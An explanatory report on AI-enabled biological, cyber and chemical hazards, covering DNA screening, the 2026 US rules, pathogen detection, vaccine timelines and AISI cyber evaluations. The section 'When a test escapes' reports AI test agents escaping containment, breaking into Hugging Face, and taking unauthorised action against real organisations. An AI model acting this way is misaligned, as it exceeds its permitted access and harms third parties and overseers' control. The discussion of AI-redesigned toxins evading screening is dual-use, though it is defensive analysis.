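Attackers need more than advice to make a pathogen, so the companies that sell synthetic DNA have a second chance to stop them. Their software compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Writing from inside the industry in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes a weakness in this method, which is that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat but keeps the dangerous function.

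A Microsoft-led team (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) tested that possibility on computers, using AI design tools to alter toxins and other dangerous proteins and then running the designs through the screening software that suppliers use. Some programs missed many of them. The team and the software's developers then worked on an upgrade that raised detection to about 97%, according to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. That figure covers the designs that looked most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous. The published article leaves out the most sensitive details, which the team offered only to vetted researchers.

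Screening programs also disagree about ordinary sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared several programs on the same data. In most disagreements, one program differed from the rest. Some disagreements arose because developers defined "sequence of concern" differently, which a shared definition could fix without any advance in AI.

Good screening software achieves little if suppliers don't use it or act on its warnings. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers. Only 5% passed the test, and the other 36 suppliers sent the pieces. Because the exercise also tested companies' staff and customer checks, it is better evidence of how screening works in practice than a comparison of software. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers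 to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Its other targets, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), include having more than 80% of companies check both orders and customers.

### The American rules of November 2026

Screening DNA orders costs money and loses some sales, so a company that skips it can undercut one that does not. Since 2024 the US government has had a framework that directed federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they did so. A change due in October 2026 would have required suppliers to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble a listed threat. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the government still had not issued the promised guidance less than two weeks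 before the deadline.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- **Suppliers** must verify their customers and run orders above a short minimum length through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. They must report suspicious orders they cannot resolve and keep records for at least eight years.
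- **NIST** will test suppliers and their software by posing as an attacker, instead of accepting a company's assurance.
- **Benchtop synthesizers**, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- **Researchers** who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

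The policy does not come into full force until October 2027, so its effect is still unknown. It also covers only people and organisations that take federal research money. A supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to start screening.

Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply to new benchtop machines but not to those already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it.

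Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every gene synthesis provider to screen, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). An American law could also have some effect abroad, since foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, as Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

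### Finding a pathogen nobody was looking for

An ordinary laboratory test checks for a particular microbe. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that doctors did not suspect. AI can help sort millions of short genetic fragments and pick out those that look unfamiliar or altered.

Sequencing is the best tested of the technologies for early detection. The US Naval Research Laboratory and its partners have developed a portable sequencing system that identifies pathogens in less than 30 minutes and can be used by military staff without formal laboratory training. The developers tried it in exercises from the desert to the Arctic, and the military is now issuing it to units, according to DVIDS's *Joint Service Program Delivers Genetic Intelligence for the Modern Battlefield*. But in a slow-starting outbreak, weeks could pass before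 anyone thinks to take a sample.

Hospital records give a better idea of the error rate. Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Medicine*, reviewed seven years of metagenomic tests on nearly 5,000 samples, mostly of spinal fluid, at a California university hospital. The tests found 63% of infections and correctly gave a negative result in 99.6% of cases without one. That is useful for a patient with an unexplained illness. But if a country tested 10,000 healthy people a day with the same accuracy, it would get about 40 false alarms, and staff would have to investigate each one.

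One sewage sample can cover a whole city, though most of the genetic material in it comes from harmless microbes. A new virus may therefore be detectable only after many people have caught it. AI can speed up the search through the data, but it cannot find a virus whose genetic material is not in the sample.

### Tracing an engineered pathogen

Investigators may also need to know whether someone altered a pathogen, and who did it. Laboratories have habits, such as favouring certain methods and pieces of DNA, that AI can learn to recognise. Crook and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Communications*, reported a contest in which teams tried to identify which of more than 1,300 laboratories had made a piece of engineered DNA. The best entry ranked the right laboratory first about four times in five.

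The contest was easier than a criminal investigation because the DNA came from a public collection to which the laboratories had openly contributed. An attacker might work in a laboratory with no public record, or copy another group's methods. Investigators also need evidence that will convince a court or a foreign government. In the anthrax case, even having the spores was not enough to prove who had sent them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, concluded in a 2026 report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* that the United States was still not fully ready to identify who was responsible for the next attack.

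Newer tools are at an earlier stage. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Google DeepMind has demonstrated SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden marker in the sequence of an AI-designed protein. The marker could help trace a protein made with a cooperating developer's tool, but an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't add one.

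### Fast designs and slow trials

AI has made it easier to design molecules that might treat or prevent disease. Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, used a team of AI agents to design 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the COVID-19 virus. In laboratory tests, two of them bound better to recent variants. This is a promising start for a drug, but binding to the virus is only the first of many things a treatment has to do.

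Vaccine design for familiar kinds of virus was already fast before the recent advances in AI. The table breaks down the 342 days between the publication of the COVID-19 genome and the US authorisation of Moderna's vaccine.

| Step | Days | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 2 | Almost nothing here, but possibly years for a harder target such as HIV |
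| Making the first doses and getting permission to test them | 63 | Planning and paperwork |
| Human trials | 259 | Choosing sites, checking data and writing reports |
| Review by the regulator | 18 | Reading and cross-checking documents |

If AI had halved the time spent on everything except the trials, the vaccine would have arrived about six weeks sooner. Most of the trial time went on steps that software cannot replace, such as waiting for volunteers to develop immunity and for enough of them to be exposed to the virus. AI would also do less to speed up the manufacture and distribution that followed.

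Results from other drugs suggest a similar limit. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Discovery Today*, found that 80 to 90% of molecules discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is close to average. The sample was small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at producing safe molecules than at predicting which ones would work.

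In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million of public money, according to its text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits can help design molecules but cannot pay for trial volunteers or a factory, so the lab's practical budget is much smaller than £300 million. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that a separate £65 million will go to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and that the government has yet to explain in detail how the lab will operate.

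### Should defence get a head start?

The best-known case for developing protective technology first is *My techno-optimism*, a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He argued that some inventions favour attackers and others favour defenders, and that people can choose which to speed up. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He argued partly on political grounds that cheap, widespread protection can keep a society safe without giving one authority the power to watch everyone, which is the remedy that worried Bostrom. For biology, Buterin favours measures such as cleaner air, early detection and better vaccines.

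OpenAI also describes its biology programme as defensive acceleration. But the company decides who gets its most capable tools, whereas Buterin wanted to avoid concentrating power in a few organisations.

The main objection is that the same tools can help attackers. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete virus genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. Viruses of this kind infect only bacteria, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But biosecurity experts fear a general ability to design viruses. Attackers may also benefit sooner, because they don't have to run safety trials or vaccinate a population. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an assessment by RAND researchers that biology now favours the attacker. Defenders' one advantage is better access to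 money, equipment and knowledge, and it may shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

This objection is persuasive for tools that design viruses or proteins. It is much weaker for air filters, respirators and DNA screening, which are of little use to an attacker, so Buterin's case is strongest for technologies in which AI plays a small part. Giving vetted defenders access to design tools first gives them a head start, but perhaps only of months.

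The War on the Rocks commentary *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher who works on AI and virus evolution, argues that current AI can help people modify existing viruses but cannot invent wholly new ones. Defence therefore depends mainly on being able to stop viruses that scientists already know, which strengthens the case for CEPI's plan to test prototype vaccines in advance.

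### When several layers fail together

No single measure is reliable, so most biosecurity strategies combine several. RAND (2026) proposed nine measures in August. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one would expand the screening of biological materials and the people who buy them. Two would monitor how people use AI models and have companies and governments share warning signs with each other. The last three, early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response, are meant to deter attackers as well as limit the harm. Guerra explained in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that the strategy targets epidemics at least ten times as large as COVID-19.

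RAND expects different measures to work on different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with little money or training. A state can train its own scientists and make its own DNA, so it is more likely to hold back because an attack would be costly, would probably fail, or would expose it.

That difference affects how much protection the layers provide together. Suppose three layers each fail to stop 27% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is:

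0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 2%

Now suppose, with the same average, that nine in ten attempts come from amateurs, who get past each layer 20% of the time, and one in ten comes from a skilled team, which gets past each layer 90% of the time. The chance becomes:

0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 8%

The overall success rate is then 8%, four times the earlier figure, although each layer on its own performs exactly as well as before. Skilled teams account for about nine in ten of the successful attempts. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the rate only to 6.7%, because it would mostly stop amateurs already stopped by the other layers. A measure that halved the successes of skilled teams and amateurs alike, as clean air or a ready vaccine might, would reduce it to 4%.

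Layers of defence can also share a weakness. If DNA suppliers all use the same screening software, a design that gets past one will get past the rest. Sharing information can help, since someone who tries several AI models and several suppliers may look harmless in each one's records but suspicious to an investigator who sees the whole pattern. This is still a proposal, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that it would need a central system that no single organisation can provide.

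Outsiders have tested AI models' safeguards by attacking them and have placed test orders with DNA suppliers, and soldiers have used portable sequencers in the field. In 2025, Britain rehearsed its pandemic response in Exercise Pegasus, which mainly tested decisions by ministers and officials. Each of these exercises covered only one or two layers of defence, so they provide little evidence of how often a capable attacker would get past every layer.

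## Do the same conclusions hold for cyberattacks and other AI-enabled hazards?

Cyberattacks provide the best available check on the arguments about AI-enabled biological risk. Criminals and governments attack computer systems every day, so people who forecast cyberattacks can find out within months whether they were right. Researchers can also test AI on a whole cyberattack, because every step takes place on a computer.

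### How quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, calculates a time horizon like METR's, but for tasks that involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. It uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

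AISI could not tell whether those two models marked a new, faster trend, because its test was nearly too easy to measure them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI, to keep results comparable, limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

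AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must work through from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6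 Sol failed every time. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but they were still too low.

### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no real users, cloud services or neglected old equipment. A set-up error also gave the models direct access to internal services that they should have reached only by breaking into other machines. AISI's forecast was therefore about a harder test than the models took, although GPT-5.6 Sol still failed the easier version.

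The most important omission is probably security staff. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the score for evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Alert defenders may still be able to stop attacks that would succeed on an unwatched network.

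Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the same model. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that meets either of two criteria, both of which involve attacking "hardened" systems without human help. The two companies probably mean different things by "hardened".

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy, the simulated network, may be more secure than many real ones.

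### Have losses grown as fast as capability?

Victims of online crime, mostly in the United States, reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time and linked them to $893 million of the losses, or about 4%. The true figure may be higher, since victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, so most of this money was lost to deception rather than to the kind of attack that AISI tests.

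British figures on serious attacks are more relevant. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) gives 429 for the year before, nearly half of them nationally significant. If the NCSC counted both years the same way, nationally significant incidents fell by more than half while AI's measured skill rose severalfold. However, one year's count can be misleading, and few attackers had access to the best models.

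The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers have adopted tools built for legitimate security testing that let an AI model plan an attack, examine the results and try again. The attacks mostly exploit weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains. AI has made these attacks faster and cheaper but not more sophisticated.

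The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" increase the number of attacks on systems that lacked the latest security fixes. Attacks have increased, but the recent wave has depended more on carelessness than on missing fixes.

In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators have not published their findings. The department took some services offline but kept making payments, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

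Attackers may soon have better models. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a model of similar ability could be free to download by the spring of 2027. It could take longer, because AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

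### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Others had given similar warnings since the early 1990s. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked 1,642 technology experts and other interested people whether a major cyberattack would cause widespread harm to a nation by 2025, meaning significant loss of life or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Sixty-one percent said yes.

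The closest case is NotPetya, malicious software that the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military. On 27 June 2017 the attackers released it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself to companies around the world within hours and made their data unreadable. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, just short of Pew's threshold. Nobody is known to have died as a direct result.

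The shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which it did in ten days. Its chairman said that staff working largely by hand had kept shipments to within 20% of normal. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had disconnected a machine in Ghana before the attack, because that machine held the only surviving copy of some essential network data.

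Forecasters who predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor underestimated how well people could work around broken computers, as did those who expected the year 2000 bug to bring down whole countries. Such workarounds have limits, especially in hospitals. In 2024 criminals disabled the computers of a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death.

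### Finding flaws and installing repairs

The flaws that NotPetya used included one that Microsoft had patched 105 days before the attack, but many companies had not installed the patch everywhere.

AI systems can now find and repair some software flaws themselves. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest between seven automated systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and repaired 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

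Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before attackers can. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Futurescot reports that the NCSC is planning a "Cyber Shield" that would use advanced AI to find and respond to threats across Britain.

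Finding more flaws helps only if someone fixes them, as the NCSC warns in guidance summarised by Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. In 2024 the telecoms company Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws known to be under attack, counting from the release of the repair. If they kept fixing the rest at the same rate, the share still exposed after *d* days would be:

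2^(−*d*/55)

An attacker who needs 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw would find 69% of systems still exposed. If AI cuts that time to one day, 99% would be exposed. To bring the share down to 10% by the end of the first day, organisations would have to patch half of their remaining exposed systems every seven hours, so the NCSC now advises them to install patches within hours instead of days.

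Installing every update immediately is also risky. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and NotPetya arrived in an update. Organisations have good reason to test updates before installing them, but attackers can exploit the unfixed flaws in the meantime.

### When a test escapes

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain AI agents it was testing, and they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

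AISI has had a similar failure. During one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

These incidents show that AI agents can cause harm that no person intended, whereas the usual chain from capability to catastrophe assumes that someone intends it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. An agent in a computer-based biology test could not start an epidemic merely by escaping, because a person or machine would still have to make the pathogen. That protection would weaken if developers connected agents to automated laboratories.

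### Three hazards compared

Chemical weapons differ from both cyber and biological ones mainly because the damage they do depends on how much of the substance an attacker can make and deliver.

| Hazard | Does the harm spread by itself? | How fast can a repair reach people? | What materials does an attacker need? | How many past events are there? | How large is the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
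| Cyber | Sometimes, between computers with the same weakness | Hours to send out, often weeks to install | A computer and network access | Thousands every year | Tens of billions of dollars or more; deaths if power or hospitals fail for long |
| Chemical | No | Antidotes and decontamination must arrive within minutes or hours | Large amounts of chemicals, many of them controlled | Hundreds of attacks, mostly in wars | Thousands of deaths in one attack |
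| Biological | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Masks in days if there is a stockpile; a new vaccine in months | A pathogen, or the DNA to make one, and a laboratory | A couple of dozen attacks at most, but many natural epidemics | Millions of deaths or more |

The worst cases for cyber and biology are partly judgements, because no cyberattack is known to have caused mass deaths and no biological attack is known to have killed millions. NotPetya did come close to the financial damage in the first row. The chemical figure has a precedent in the 1988 attack on the town of Halabja, where Iraq's government killed up to 5,000 people with chemical weapons.

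Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass both AISI's hardest cyber range and the written virology test. But good scores did not lead directly to harm in either field, because the cyber tests left out human defenders and the virology test left out laboratory work. Delivering defences is also a problem in both fields. Companies left computers unprotected for months after Microsoft had issued a patch, and most of the people who died of COVID-19 did so after regulators had authorised a vaccine.

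A doubling time measured on cyber tasks is poor evidence about how quickly AI will make biological attacks easier. An AI agent can attempt a cyberattack, see the result in seconds and try again thousands of times at little cost. But someone growing cells has to wait days to learn that an experiment has failed, and needs fresh materials to repeat it.

The mild outcome of most cyberattacks is also no reason to relax about biology. Maersk could restore its computers from a surviving copy, but deaths in an epidemic are irreversible. Defenders also learn from thousands of small cyberattacks every year, while the first successful attack with an engineered virus could be the largest.

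For chemical weapons, controlling materials matters more than controlling information. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company reported reversing the goal of an AI model built to avoid toxic molecules. Within six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them. An attacker with such a list would still have to obtain the ingredients, make a large quantity and deliver it, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin. AI could make chemical attacks more frequent, but the amount released would still limit the harm from each one.
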